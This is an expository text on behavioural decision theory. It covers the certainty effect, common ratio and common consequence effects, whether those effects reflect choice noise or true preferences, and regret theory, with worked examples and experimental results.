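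Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 explanation was that people ignore whatever the options share. Both options in the game include the same 75% risk of an early exit, so people leave it out and compare what remains. Prospect theory needs this editing step because its weighting formula alone, applied to the overall chances, would give the same answer for the game as for the single draw. Ruggeri and colleagues found the difference between the game and the single draw in all 19 countries they studied.

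The result is awkward for Allais, who argued that people should judge a lottery by its whole distribution of outcomes, because that distribution is the same in both forms. A prudent person who chooses the chance at 4,000 in a single draw because neither option offers security has no reason to switch to the 3,000 when the same chances arise in two steps.

It also bears on Mongin's point that people who give Allais's answers may object to treating a lottery over lotteries as a simple lottery, rather than to independence. The two-stage game gives people a one-in-four chance of receiving the option they chose, and otherwise they get nothing. The independence axiom requires them to choose as they did between the original options, and most of them did. Their choices changed when the chances were already multiplied out. This suggests that at least some apparent violations of independence come from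 the step of multiplying the chances.

### Is certainty special?

In prospect theory certainty has no privileged status. It is one end of a smooth curve. Tversky and Kahneman explained the curve's shape by diminishing sensitivity, the same principle they used for money. People notice a change in probability less the further it is from a natural boundary, and probability has two boundaries, impossibility and certainty. With the 1992 formula, ten percentage points are worth the following amounts of decision weight:

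| Change in the chance of winning | Change in decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 0.19 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.05 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.06 |
| 90% to 100% | 0.29 |

If this is right, a milder form of the effect should appear when nothing is certain, and it does. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a 90% chance of 3,000 or a 45% chance of 6,000, and 86% chose the 3,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% chose the 6,000. In both questions, the 6,000 is half as likely as the 3,000, so this is another common ratio problem, and the switch again violates expected utility. Ruggeri and colleagues replicated the result in every country they studied.

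Other evidence suggests that certainty plays a larger role. In 1989 the economist John Conlisk moved the options in Allais's problem slightly away from certainty, and most of the effect disappeared. Later reviews of the experiments have also found far fewer violations when all the outcomes are uncertain.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2009), in *Certain and Uncertain Utility*, tested the last few percentage points on 134 students. Each student answered one of three hypothetical questions about winning $10 million or $50 million:

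| Chance of $10 million | Chance of $50 million | Students | Chose $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 52 | 42.3% |
| 99% | 98% | 40 | 22.5% |
| 98% | 97% | 42 | 31.0% |

Far fewer people chose the safer prize when its chance fell from 100% to 99%. The further fall to 98% made no significant difference, and the percentage choosing the safer prize actually rose. Andreoni and Sprenger take this as evidence that people violate expected utility theory at certainty and roughly follow it elsewhere, which they believe was Allais's real intuition. They point out that he also described people as behaving like expected utility maximisers when far from certainty.

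But a smooth curve gives nearly the same prediction. The prediction for each question depends on the weight of the larger prize's chance divided by the weight of the smaller prize's chance. Under the 1992 formula, this ratio is about 0.91 in the top row and 0.96 in the middle and bottom rows. Most of the change occurs when certainty is lost, and the later change is too small to detect with about 40 people in each group.

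### A separate utility for sure outcomes

Andreoni and Sprenger expressed their interpretation as a model with two utility functions. A person values a sure outcome x at v(x), and values any real gamble by its expected utility under a different function, u. v(x) is greater than u(x) whenever x is positive. This produces the certainty effect, because a sure outcome gets a bonus that disappears as soon as there is any risk.

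The model keeps the independence axiom for choices among gambles but gives up continuity. The continuity axiom requires a sure $10 million to be exactly as good as some gamble between $50 million and nothing. If v($10 million) is greater than u($50 million), no such gamble exists, because even a 99.9999% chance of $50 million is worse than a sure $10 million.

The numbers come from an experiment in which 80 students divided money between an earlier and a later payment. Sometimes both payments were certain, and sometimes each had a 50% chance of arriving. Expected utility theory implies the same division in both cases, since halving both chances should not change the balance between them, but the students divided the money very differently. The utilities that best fitted their decisions were

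v(x) = (x − 2.41)^0.99 for sure payments, and

u(x) = (x − 2.41)^0.88 for risky ones.

The small gap between the exponents may be enough to explain the weighting curve. Researchers usually estimate the curve by asking people which sure amount they find as good as a gamble, and they assume that one utility function applies to both. If sure money has its own, higher utility, people will name low amounts for gambles, and researchers will conclude that people underweight high probabilities. Andreoni and Sprenger used their model, which has no probability weighting, to calculate answers for a set of $50 gambles. When they fitted the 1992 formula to those answers, they got γ = 0.53, which is within the range of 0.45 to 0.65 estimated from real respondents in the data they compared.

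This warning about the method is fair, because if the only evidence for the curve were comparisons between gambles and sure amounts, a jump at certainty could have produced it. Andreoni and Harbaugh removed sure outcomes from an experiment by having people trade a higher chance of winning for a larger prize, and found behaviour close to expected utility.

However, the model cannot explain why people's preferences switched when the chances fell from 90% and 45% to 0.2% and 0.1%. All four options are gambles, so the same function u should determine both choices. The estimates, which come from payments of about $20, also fit larger sums poorly. Applied to thousands of dollars, they imply that a person should prefer a sure $3,000 to a 99% chance of $7,500, but few people are likely to be that cautious.

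Andreoni and Sprenger conceded that a steep but smooth loss of value as a prize becomes less certain could fit most of their evidence, and that no finite set of data could distinguish this from a literal jump. The width of the steep region might also depend on the stakes. A 99% chance may feel like certainty when the prize is $50 but far from certain when it is $50 million.

The model also implies that a person may prefer a sure $50 to a lottery that pays either $50 or a little more, because any risk removes the bonus. That preference violates stochastic dominance, which even Allais considered part of rationality. Most theorists would count this against a theory, but one group of experimenters had already reported people who seemed to behave this way.

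### The gift-card experiment

In *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006), Gneezy, List and Wu compared what people would pay for gift cards with what they would pay for a lottery over the same cards. People offered an average of about $38 for a $50 card, but about $28 for a lottery ticket with equal chances of winning a $50 or a $100 card. They therefore valued the lottery below its worst possible outcome, the $50 card.

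In one experiment, 60 undergraduates at the University of Chicago formed three equal groups, and each group priced one item from a local bookstore. The average prices were $26.10 for the $50 card, $45.00 for the $100 card and $16.12 for the lottery. A few students, picked at random, received $100 and made the purchase for real, so naming a false price could leave them worse off. Experienced traders of baseball cards showed the same pattern. They would pay $52.72 for a card of lower value and $65.02 for a better one, but only $34.09 for an even chance of either.

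Neither a curved utility function nor the 1992 version of prospect theory can explain this, because both average the values of the outcomes with weights that add up to one, and an average cannot fall below the lowest number in it. Andreoni and Sprenger's model can explain it. With their estimates, the sure $50 is worth 45.78 units and the lottery over $50 and $100 is worth 43.13. The effect should vanish for small prizes, where the model's two utility functions are close together. By the same estimates, a lottery over $5 and $55 is worth 17.49, far more than a sure $5, which is worth 2.56.

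The usual design compares averages from different groups, so it cannot show that any one person prices the lottery below the $50 card. According to Andreoni and Sprenger, Gneezy and colleagues did not find the effect within individuals, but Doron Sonsino later found that almost 30% of the participants in an internet experiment violated the same principle. Andreoni and Sprenger also mention that people do not seem to show the effect when the prizes are immediate cash. This is evidence against their own model, because a bonus for certainty should apply to cash at least as much as to gift cards.

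Several critics thought that the participants had misunderstood the lottery. Someone who skims the question may assume that the ticket could win nothing, and a ticket that might win a $50 card is worth less than the card. Ondřej Rydval and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in very similar experiments. Uri Simonsohn addressed the objection in *Direct Risk Aversion* (2009) by rewriting the instructions to make the lottery clearer, and he still found the effect. He concluded that people may dislike uncertainty itself, regardless of how they value the outcomes. This could help explain why they buy extended warranties on cheap appliances.

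The next objection was that the original comparison was between an ordinary purchase and a strange one, so people disliked the transaction rather than the risk. It is unusual to pay for a coin flip that decides which gift card one receives. In 2013 Yang Yang and colleagues suggested that words like "lottery" and "gamble" make an offer sound like a bad deal. In 2018 Simonsohn himself, with Robert Mislavsky, argued that strange and unexplained features lower what people will pay whether or not those features involve risk.

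The way people are asked about risky prospects also affects their answers. In *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, Moon and Nelson (2015) ran seven studies and found that people seemed irrationally averse to risky prospects when they had to name a price, but gave more sensible answers when their preferences were measured in other ways. If a stable dislike of uncertainty had caused the low prices, it should have appeared in the other measures too.

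Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, reproduced the finding in two larger and more representative surveys, with qualifications. One concerned questions stating explicitly that people are guaranteed at least the worst option. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains some of the effect, and the strangeness of the purchase some of the rest. This makes the gift cards weak evidence that sure outcomes have a special utility. The common ratio problem is much harder to explain in these ways, because its questions are short, don't require people to name a price, and describe the riskier option in the same plain terms both times.

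## Is the common ratio effect a preference or noise?

Experiments on the certainty effect usually treat a person's choice as evidence of what she prefers, but people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich make each of their choices between two lotteries eleven times. Students picked the same option all eleven times in only 42% of cases, and every student changed their answer on at least one pair of lotteries. Economists call this inconsistency choice noise. Some of it comes from mistakes, and some people may like to vary their answers.

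Noise in people's choices can produce a common ratio effect even among people who maximise expected utility. Economists have made this point since the 1990s, but it became an active dispute when McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, measured preferences in a way that noise was not supposed to distort and found no systematic effect.

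### How noise imitates the effect

Suppose that a woman compares the expected utilities of two options and usually picks the higher one, but a random error sometimes tips her the other way. If the errors follow the logistic curve that economists often assume, her chance of picking the safer option is

P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one. If d is zero, she might as well toss a coin. If d is large, she hardly ever errs.

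If a sure 3,000 gives her one more unit of expected utility than an 80% chance of 4,000, then d = 1 and she takes the sure 3,000 about 73% of the time. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides both expected utilities by four, if winning nothing has a utility of zero. The difference shrinks to 0.25 while the errors stay the same size, so she takes the safer option only 56% of the time. Her utility function hasn't changed, and without the errors she would make the same choice in both questions.

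A researcher who put these questions to 100 people like her would see about 73 safe choices in the first and about 56 in the second. Comparing each person's two answers would not help much in telling noise from preference. If the errors in the two questions are independent, about 32 people would switch from the safer option to the riskier one and only 15 the other way. Noise can therefore produce both the fall in safe choices and the lopsided switching.

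Noise can also look like the reverse effect. If the woman preferred the gamble by one unit, her safe choices would rise from 27% to 44% when the chances were cut. In both cases the percentage moves towards 50% without crossing it, because dividing d by four cannot change its sign.

In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, the share of respondents choosing the safer option fell from 80% in the first question to 35% in the second, crossing 50%. If all respondents had shared the same utilities and the same logistic noise, the 80% would have implied about 59% in the second question.

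### What a mixed crowd can do

Respondents differ in their utilities, which makes noise harder to rule out. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer the sure sum by two units of utility, and the other 40 prefer the gamble by ten. In the first question, about 53 people take the sure sum, nearly all of them from the larger group. When both chances of winning are divided by four, the differences shrink to 0.5 and 2.5 units. Many in the larger group now err, few in the smaller group do, and only about 40 people take the safer option. The majority has switched to the riskier option, although everyone maximises expected utility apart from their errors.

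In an appendix posted before the 2024 paper appeared, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) showed that such mixtures can lower the share of safe choices by up to 50 percentage points between the two questions. They assumed only that each person favours the same side in both questions and picks the favoured option at least half the time. The 1979 fall was 45 points, so noise could in principle have produced it.

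That would be odd, though, because noise would have to affect people who favour the safer option mainly when the chances of winning are low, and people who favour the gamble mainly when one option is certain. If cutting the chances makes nobody's choices more accurate, as the logistic formula implies, the share of safe choices can fall by at most half. An 80% share, for example, could fall to 40% but not to 35%. With only about 100 respondents, however, the five-point difference between 40% and 35% could be due to chance.

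Some later experiments exceed the 50-point limit. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) collects data from 39 articles, including a 2001 study by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum with 740 participants. About 90% of them preferred a sure $50 to a 50% chance of $100, but only 35% preferred a 2% chance of $50 to a 1% chance of $100. In a 2019 experiment by Leland and colleagues, 93% of choices favored a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but only 31% favored a 5% chance of $30 over a 4% chance of $40. Most experiments stay within the limit, but expected utility with ordinary noise explains these two poorly.

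### Asking for a sum instead of a choice

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking people for valuations. A participant first states what sure sum would be as good as, say, an 80% chance of $40. She then states what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $40. An expected utility maximiser without noise gives the same sum both times. Someone with a real common ratio preference gives a higher sum the second time, because the sum is no longer certain and must be larger to make up for that.

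An error in a choice matters only if it changes which option the person picks, and this happens more often when the options are close. An error in a valuation raises or lowers the answer by some amount. If answers are too high as often and by as much as they are too low, the errors cancel out in the average, even if the second answer is much noisier than the first. Researchers can also count how many people gave a higher sum the second time. If the errors are symmetric, about half of expected utility maximisers should do so.

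In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. Individuals differed widely, and those whose valuations fitted the common ratio pattern were also more likely to show it in their choices. When the same participants answered the usual paired questions, the effect could appear even among people whose valuations showed no such preference.

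Averages are not entirely safe, as McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledged. Take the woman from the first section whose utility is the square root of her winnings. An even chance of $100 is worth a sure $25 to her. Suppose that she misjudges the utility of each lottery by 0.5, too high or too low with equal probability:

| Question | If she errs low | If she errs high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
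| What sure sum is as good as a 50% chance of $100? | $20.25 | $30.25 | $25.25 |
| For what sum is a 25% chance as good as a 12.5% chance of $100? | $9.00 | $49.00 | $29.00 |

Her second average is higher even though her preferences obey expected utility. This happens because the same error changes her answer more when the chances are low, and the curve of her utility function turns equal errors in utility into unequal errors in dollars. Counting which answer is higher avoids this problem, since $9 and $49 are equally likely. In this standard case, the bias makes the averages more likely to show the effect, so it cannot explain why the 2024 experiment didn't find one.

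The result may also depend on what people are asked to state. In an earlier experiment by Castillo and Eil, people valued a 40% chance of $10 at a sure $3.95 on average. This rose to $4.41 when both chances were a quarter as large, as a common ratio preference would predict. But Castillo and Eil also asked how large a prize people would need for a 40% chance of winning it to match a sure $4. The average answer was $9.77, rising to $10.22 with the reduced chances. People therefore demanded a larger prize to take the riskier option when neither option was certain, which is the reverse of the common ratio effect.

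### The majority test

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) questions whether the woman who takes the safer option 73% and then 56% of the time obeys expected utility. The logistic model adds a new random error to her utility for each lottery every time she chooses, so the rankings she acts on generally violate the independence axiom. She may even choose a stochastically dominated lottery.

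Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different model in 2006, in which a person's utility for money varies. She may be bolder at one moment and more cautious at another, but she always maximises the expected value of her current utility. Dividing both chances by four therefore changes none of her choices, and she takes the safer option 73% of the time in both questions. If noise works this way, any systematic fall in safe choices contradicts expected utility, and the old experiments need no correction. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people make more errors when options are closer in value, which is the feature of the logistic model that creates the problem.

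Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a test that works under both models. Under this test, a common ratio effect is present only if at least half of the choices favour the safer option in the first question and at least half favour the riskier option in the second, with a strict majority in one of them. Kahneman and Tversky presented their results in much the same way. By this standard, the effect appears in 41% of the 143 experimental designs in Blavatskyy and colleagues' collection, and the reverse effect in 7%. In the choice data from the 2024 experiment, each appears in 10%.

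The test can mislead when researchers apply it to groups. The imaginary crowd whose safe choices fell from 53 to 40 would count as showing the effect, although everyone in it maximised expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that group data are useful only to the extent that people share preferences, but they argue that a test that allows for every possible mixture of preferences would almost never reject expected utility. In one set of 10,000 simulated experiments, where the choosers followed prospect theory with some noise, the permissive test rejected expected utility three times and the majority test 9,727 times.

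They also prove that any two average valuations, however far apart, could come from an expected utility maximiser with symmetric errors. Counting how many people gave the higher sum the second time is no more reliable than comparing averages if the errors in a person's two answers can depend on each other in any way. So the 2024 valuations cannot prove that people lack the preference. But the proof shows only that a suitable combination of risk aversion and errors exists, and gives no reason to think that one hid a real effect among the 900 participants.

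The 10% rate of classic effects in the 2024 data is less damaging to prospect theory than it looks. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a prospect theory chooser would pick across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Her preference switched in the classic direction in 383 of them, or 10.5%. In most of the others, one option was so much better that she chose it both times. But she never switched in the opposite direction, so prospect theory doesn't explain the 10% rate of reverse effects.

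### Using the time people take

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that the older experiments could not distinguish noise from preference, but think response times can. People decide quickly when they like one option much better, and slowly when they like the options about equally.

Suppose that a student picks the safer option in eight of eleven repetitions. She may still prefer the riskier one if her errors are lopsided, so that modest errors tip her towards safety eight times and the other three errors push strongly towards risk. In that case, her eight safe choices should be slow, because she was nearly indifferent at those moments, and her three risky choices should be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore conclude that she prefers the safer option only if

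p(S) × F(S, t) ≥ p(R) × F(R, t) for every time t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. Here p(S) is the share of repetitions in which she picks the safer option, and F(S, t) is the share of those choices that take her no longer than t. The other side gives the same figures for the riskier option. In plain terms, safe choices must be at least as common as risky ones among her fastest answers, and must stay so as slower answers are added. If the condition holds, every model in a very broad family that fits her choices and times implies that she prefers the safer option, whatever her utility function and errors. If it fails for both options, the researchers draw no conclusion.

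The 115 students made 198 choices each, and one choice, picked at random, counted for real money. In a typical common ratio problem, a student could have 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs, and then a 25% chance of 16 or a 20% chance of 21. On average, the method identified a preference in 89% of a student's pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report how many students preferred the riskier option in each question, and their test statistics imply the following rates of genuine reversal:

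| Common ratio problem | Students with a clear preference in both questions | Switched from safer to riskier | Switched from riskier to safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set I | 94 | 59% | 6% |
| Set II | 95 | 62% | 8% |
| Set III | 97 | 46% | 9% |

The common consequence effect was weaker. When the shared outcome changed from a prize to nothing, the share of students who preferred the riskier option rose from 37% to 52% in one problem and from 34% to 53% in another. In the third problem it barely changed, from 33% to 31%.

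These results are hard to attribute to noise, and unlike the majority test they concern individuals, so differences between people cannot explain them. But they don't rule out a stable mistake. A student who misjudges a 20% chance in the same way every time will answer quickly and consistently, and the method will classify the mistake as a preference. Testing whether people would stand by such choices on reflection requires a different kind of experiment.

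Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also doubt that noise in valuations is symmetric, which the 2024 count of higher and lower sums requires. If noise is symmetric, their timing condition should always hold, but it failed in about 10% of cases in Zurich and in 23% to 43% of cases in three other datasets. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with limited repetitions some failures would occur by chance even if noise were symmetric.

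Older evidence indicates that people's answers depend on how researchers ask. Experimenters have known since the 1970s that many people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) found that responses to common ratio problems differed systematically depending on whether people chose between the options, priced them or rated how happy they would be with them. *Ranking versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports a similar difference between choosing from pairs of lotteries and ranking a set of them. Its data suggest that much of the common ratio effect may come from the pairwise procedure, although other violations of expected utility persisted in the rankings.

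Both sides may therefore be right about their own data. McGranaghan and colleagues showed that a fall in safe choices does not by itself establish a preference, and they found no general tendency towards the effect using one way of measuring preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that many people reverse their choices for reasons other than noise, at least when the questions resemble the classic ones.

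### The numbers in the question

Classic questions make up a large part of the evidence. Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed 14,909 pairs of answers to common ratio problems and compared the number of people who switched in each direction. They had previously done the same for Allais's common consequence problem:

| | Designs | Classic effect | No effect | Reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 143 | 59% | 30% | 10% |
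| Common consequence | 81 | 47% | 33% | 20% |

Kahneman and Tversky's own common ratio results are missing because the raw data are lost. The 59% for switching mostly in one direction is higher than the 41% from the majority test, partly because such switching can occur without changing the majority choice, and noise alone can produce it.

The common ratio effect was more likely when the second question cut the chances by a larger factor, when the safer prize was close to the riskier one, and when the prizes were large and hypothetical. In Leland and colleagues' data, 24 of the 137 people who chose between the $30 and $40 prizes switched in the classic direction when the chances were cut to three quarters of their original size, 54 when they were cut to a quarter, and 87 when they were cut to a twentieth. Presentation also mattered. With the chances cut to a quarter, only 11 of 137 switched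 when the lotteries were shown as frequencies instead of plain probabilities.

In an experiment that Blavatskyy published in 2010, 93 people chose between a sure sum and a 75% chance of $40. They also chose between the same prizes with both chances divided by three. The sure sum varied:

| Safer prize | Chose it when it was certain | Chose it with a one-in-three chance |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | 91% | 83% |
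| $30 | 72% | 87% |
| $25 | 42% | 56% |
| $20 | 26% | 52% |
| $15 | 9% | 37% |

The percentages for $35 and $15 move towards 50% from opposite sides, as they would with noise. For $30, safe choices were already in the majority and became more common, which neither the certainty effect nor simple noise can explain. Blavatskyy presented these lotteries as frequencies and paid real money, so the experiment differs from the classic ones in more than its prizes. It still shows that an experimenter can make the effect appear or reverse by changing one sum.

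The noise argument applies less to the common consequence problem. In Allais's two questions, the difference in expected utility between the safer and riskier gambles is the same, because the shared outcome cancels out. With logistic noise, choice probabilities depend only on this difference, so the percentage of safe choices should be the same in both questions. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) introduces a test in which expected utility maximisers with logistic noise cannot appear to violate the theory. Noise could still matter if sure outcomes are easier to evaluate. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could identify a preference in 93% of the pairs that included a sure option and in 86% of those that didn't, which hints that sure outcomes are easier to evaluate.

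To find out how general the effects are and where they occur, an experimenter has to keep the questions related and vary the numbers systematically instead of choosing them at random. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes from a continuous range, then almost certainly no set of answers can contradict expected utility. A contradiction requires questions that are related in the way Allais's are, and random questions practically never are. Lim and Strzalecki found no violations in choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries.

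### Both effects across a wider range

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, did this with 2,102 online participants. They connected the two classic problems by using the same low-probability choice in both:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | $27 for certain | 90% chance of $35 |
| Mixture | $27 for certain | 90% chance of $27, 9% chance of $35, 1% chance of nothing |
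| Low chances | 10% chance of $27 | 9% chance of $35 |

The plain-gamble and low-chances choices form a common ratio problem. The mixture and low-chances choices form a common consequence problem, because replacing the 90% chance of $27 that both mixture options share with a 90% chance of nothing produces the low-chances choice. Comparing the plain-gamble and mixture choices shows whether people choose differently when a gamble replaces only part of a sure sum instead of all of it. An expected utility maximiser takes the safer option in all three choices or the riskier option in all three.

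The experiment varied the plain gamble's chance of winning (90% in the example) and the ratio used to scale down the chances (one tenth), for 20 combinations in all. Each participant gave valuations for four combinations and then made ordinary choices. Both classic effects appeared in the average valuations near the classic numbers, where the gamble is likely to pay and the ratio is small. The common ratio preference weakened as the ratio grew and disappeared at the two largest ratios. The common consequence preference was small when the gamble's chance of winning was high, and it became a substantial reverse preference when that chance was low. Blavatskyy and colleagues had similarly found, in earlier work on the Allais paradox, that reversals were more likely when the riskier option's best prize was less probable.

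The ordinary choices showed the same pattern with more noise. McGranaghan and colleagues had used a pilot study to select questions in which the biases from noise would roughly cancel out. The group found no systematic common ratio preference in its 2024 valuations, and with the same method it has now found a modest one that depends on the numbers used. This makes it hard to attribute the common ratio effect to noise alone. But the common consequence effect is reversed so often that it is just as hard to treat the certainty effect as a general feature of people's preferences.

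Participants also tended to prefer a mixture of the sure sum and the gamble to either one alone, although the mixture gives up certainty. They liked mixtures especially when the gamble's chance of winning or the ratio was low. Prospect theory and the other leading alternatives to expected utility predict both classic effects, and most of them imply that people dislike mixtures or don't care about them. A common ratio preference, a reverse common consequence preference and a liking for mixtures appeared together across much of the range, and none of these models fits that combination. It was the most common of 27 possible patterns but accounted for only 15% of individual observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise.

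They propose that people judge a lottery by its "upside potential", weighing the chance of winning something against how good the winnings are likely to be. A person with a sure $27 may like the mixture because it adds a 9% chance of $35 and lowers her chance of winning something only from 100% to 99%. Taking the whole gamble would lower it to 90%. The model also fits the old finding that people tend to seek risk when the chance of a gain is small and avoid it when the chance is large.

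McGranaghan and colleagues built the model to explain these results, so its success with them is weak evidence for it. Lotteries they did not use would provide a stronger test. Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, have registered a study of one neglected group, lotteries with a high probability of paying the best prize. Theories that agree about the classic questions sometimes make different predictions about these lotteries.

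## Choosing to avoid regret

Prospect theory, the idea of upside potential and the model with a separate utility for sure outcomes all value each lottery separately, and the person takes the one with the higher value. In 1982 the decision analyst David Bell and, independently, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that people compare the options with each other. Someone who turns down a sure 3,000 for an 80% chance of 4,000, and then wins nothing, knows she could have had 3,000. If she expects to regret that, she has a reason to take the sure 3,000 that doesn't depend on how she weighs probabilities.

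### Comparing options state by state

Regret theory uses Savage's states of the world. Suppose that option A pays a₁ in the first state, a₂ in the second and so on, that option B pays b₁, b₂ and so on, and that the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. In the version that Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, sets out, a person prefers A to B if

p₁Φ(a₁, b₁) + p₂Φ(a₂, b₂) + … + pₙΦ(aₙ, bₙ) > 0.

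Φ(a, b) is the net advantage of having chosen the option that pays a when the other would have paid b. It includes the value of the money and any regret or rejoicing. It is zero when a and b are equal, and swapping them only changes its sign. If Φ(a, b) is u(a) − u(b), the person maximises expected utility.

A person is regret-averse if, for any three outcomes x > y > z,

Φ(x, z) > Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z).

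One large gap between what she got and what she could have had therefore matters more than two smaller gaps that add up to the same amount. A simple function with this property raises each gap, in thousands, to the power of 1.5. A gap of 3,000 then counts as 3^1.5 ≈ 5.20, whereas gaps of 1,000 and 2,000 count as 1 and 2.83, for a total of 3.83.

With this function, she chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble has a 0.80 probability of being better by 1,000, a difference the function values at 1, so it scores 0.80 × 1 = 0.80. The sure sum has a 0.20 probability of being better by 3,000, a difference the function values at 5.20, so it scores 0.20 × 5.20 = 1.04.

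In the second choice, between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, the answer depends on which states each lottery wins in. If two separate draws decide the lotteries, there is a 15% chance that only the 4,000 would have paid, and the gap between 4,000 and nothing counts as 4^1.5 = 8. Or one draw from 100 tickets could decide both, with the 3,000 paying on tickets 1 to 25 and the 4,000 on tickets 1 to 20.

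| Choice | Score for 3,000 | Score for 4,000 | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.20 × 5.20 = 1.04 | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | 3,000 |
| 25% or 20% chance, separate draws | 0.20 × 5.20 = 1.04 | 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.25 | 4,000 |
| 25% or 20% chance, same tickets | 0.05 × 5.20 = 0.26 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 3,000 |

The first two rows reproduce the common ratio effect without probability weighting. Both scores in the last row are a quarter of those in the first, because both options pay nothing on 75 tickets, leaving nothing to regret. The chances of winning are the same in the last two rows, so prospect theory predicts the same choice in both, but regret theory predicts that people will no longer switch to the 4,000 when the tickets overlap.

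The same arithmetic explains two other findings from 1979. If the sums are losses, every preference reverses. The person gambles to avoid the sure loss but takes the smaller loss when both chances are low and the draws are separate. In the two-stage game, a player who goes out at the first stage wins nothing with either option. The game therefore belongs in the last row of the table, where the person chooses the 3,000, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. Regret theory explains this choice without a separate editing step.

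Regret theory also suggests another possible explanation for Savage's change of mind. In his table of 100 tickets, Gambles 3 and 4 both pay nothing on tickets 12 to 100, so these tickets don't affect the choice between them, and a regret-averse person must answer both of Allais's questions the same way. If Savage had first pictured Gambles 3 and 4 as separate draws, regret could have led him to choose Gamble 4, and his table would then have changed the problem as well as clarified it.

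The power of 1.5 is only an illustration, and some versions of the theory need much stronger regret. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use a formula of Bell's in which getting y when the other option would have paid z is worth

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

They note that the formula fits both majority choices if λ is at least 0.003. At that value, though, missing out on $3,000 hurts as much as losing about $8,100, and missing out on $4,000 as much as losing about $163,000. Rejoicing is never worth more than a dollar. Money has no diminishing utility in this formula, so regret alone has to explain the choices.

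### Choosing the worse lottery

A theory that compares outcomes within states can favour a lottery that is worse overall. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested this in *Are Preferences Monotonic?* (1992). One of their questions offered these two lotteries:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | £0 | £10 | £3 | £0 |
| Second lottery | £3 | £3 | £0 | £10 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying £10. The first has a 62% chance of paying at least £3 and the second only 58%, so the first stochastically dominates the second. But someone who takes the first lottery has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had £10. With the power of 1.5 now applied to differences in pounds, the second lottery scores higher, at 7.26 compared with 5.89 for the first.

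*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people stand by such choices, using tripled payoffs. It reports that 42% of the 90 participants in the 1992 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden took the dominated lottery. This is a minority, and some of them may have chosen it by mistake, since the lotteries differ by only 12 pence in average payoff. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden still concluded that their experiment as a whole gave clear evidence of the violations that regret theory predicts.

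A related prediction of regret aversion failed. Suppose three states are equally likely. One option pays £20, £10 and £0 in the three states, and the other pays £10, £0 and £20. Each option gives each sum with the same probability, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent. The first option is better by £10 in two states, and the second is better by £20 in the third. A regret-averse person should strictly prefer the second, because the regret from one £20 gap outweighs the regret from two £10 gaps. When the 1992 experiment tested pairs of this kind, people's choices were entirely consistent with expected utility. This result is awkward for regret theory because the same assumption of regret aversion yields both this prediction and the earlier one.

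A person who follows regret theory never takes an option that pays less in every state, because each term in the sum would count against it. Quiggin (1990) worked out the exact dominance rule such a person obeys, which is stronger than this minimal rule but weaker than stochastic dominance.

### Preferences that run in circles

Regret theory can also violate transitivity. Humphrey used sets of three options such as these:

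| Option | Pays | On tickets |
|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | 1–30 |
| B | £8 | 1–60 |
| C | £4 | 1–100 |

Suppose the person has a curved utility function, x^0.75, and differences in utility are raised to the power of 1.5. She then prefers B to A by 3.11 to 2.38, and C to B by 1.90 to 1.61, but she prefers A to C by 4.31 to 3.33. When she compares A directly with C, the £14 she might miss counts for more than the £10 and £4 steps did separately, which is enough to make her prefer A.

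In papers published in 1989 and 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported that people violated transitivity in this way. The direction of the cycles made the evidence persuasive. People who answer carelessly may produce cycles in either direction, but regret-averse people can only produce the cycle in which they choose B over A, C over B and A over C.

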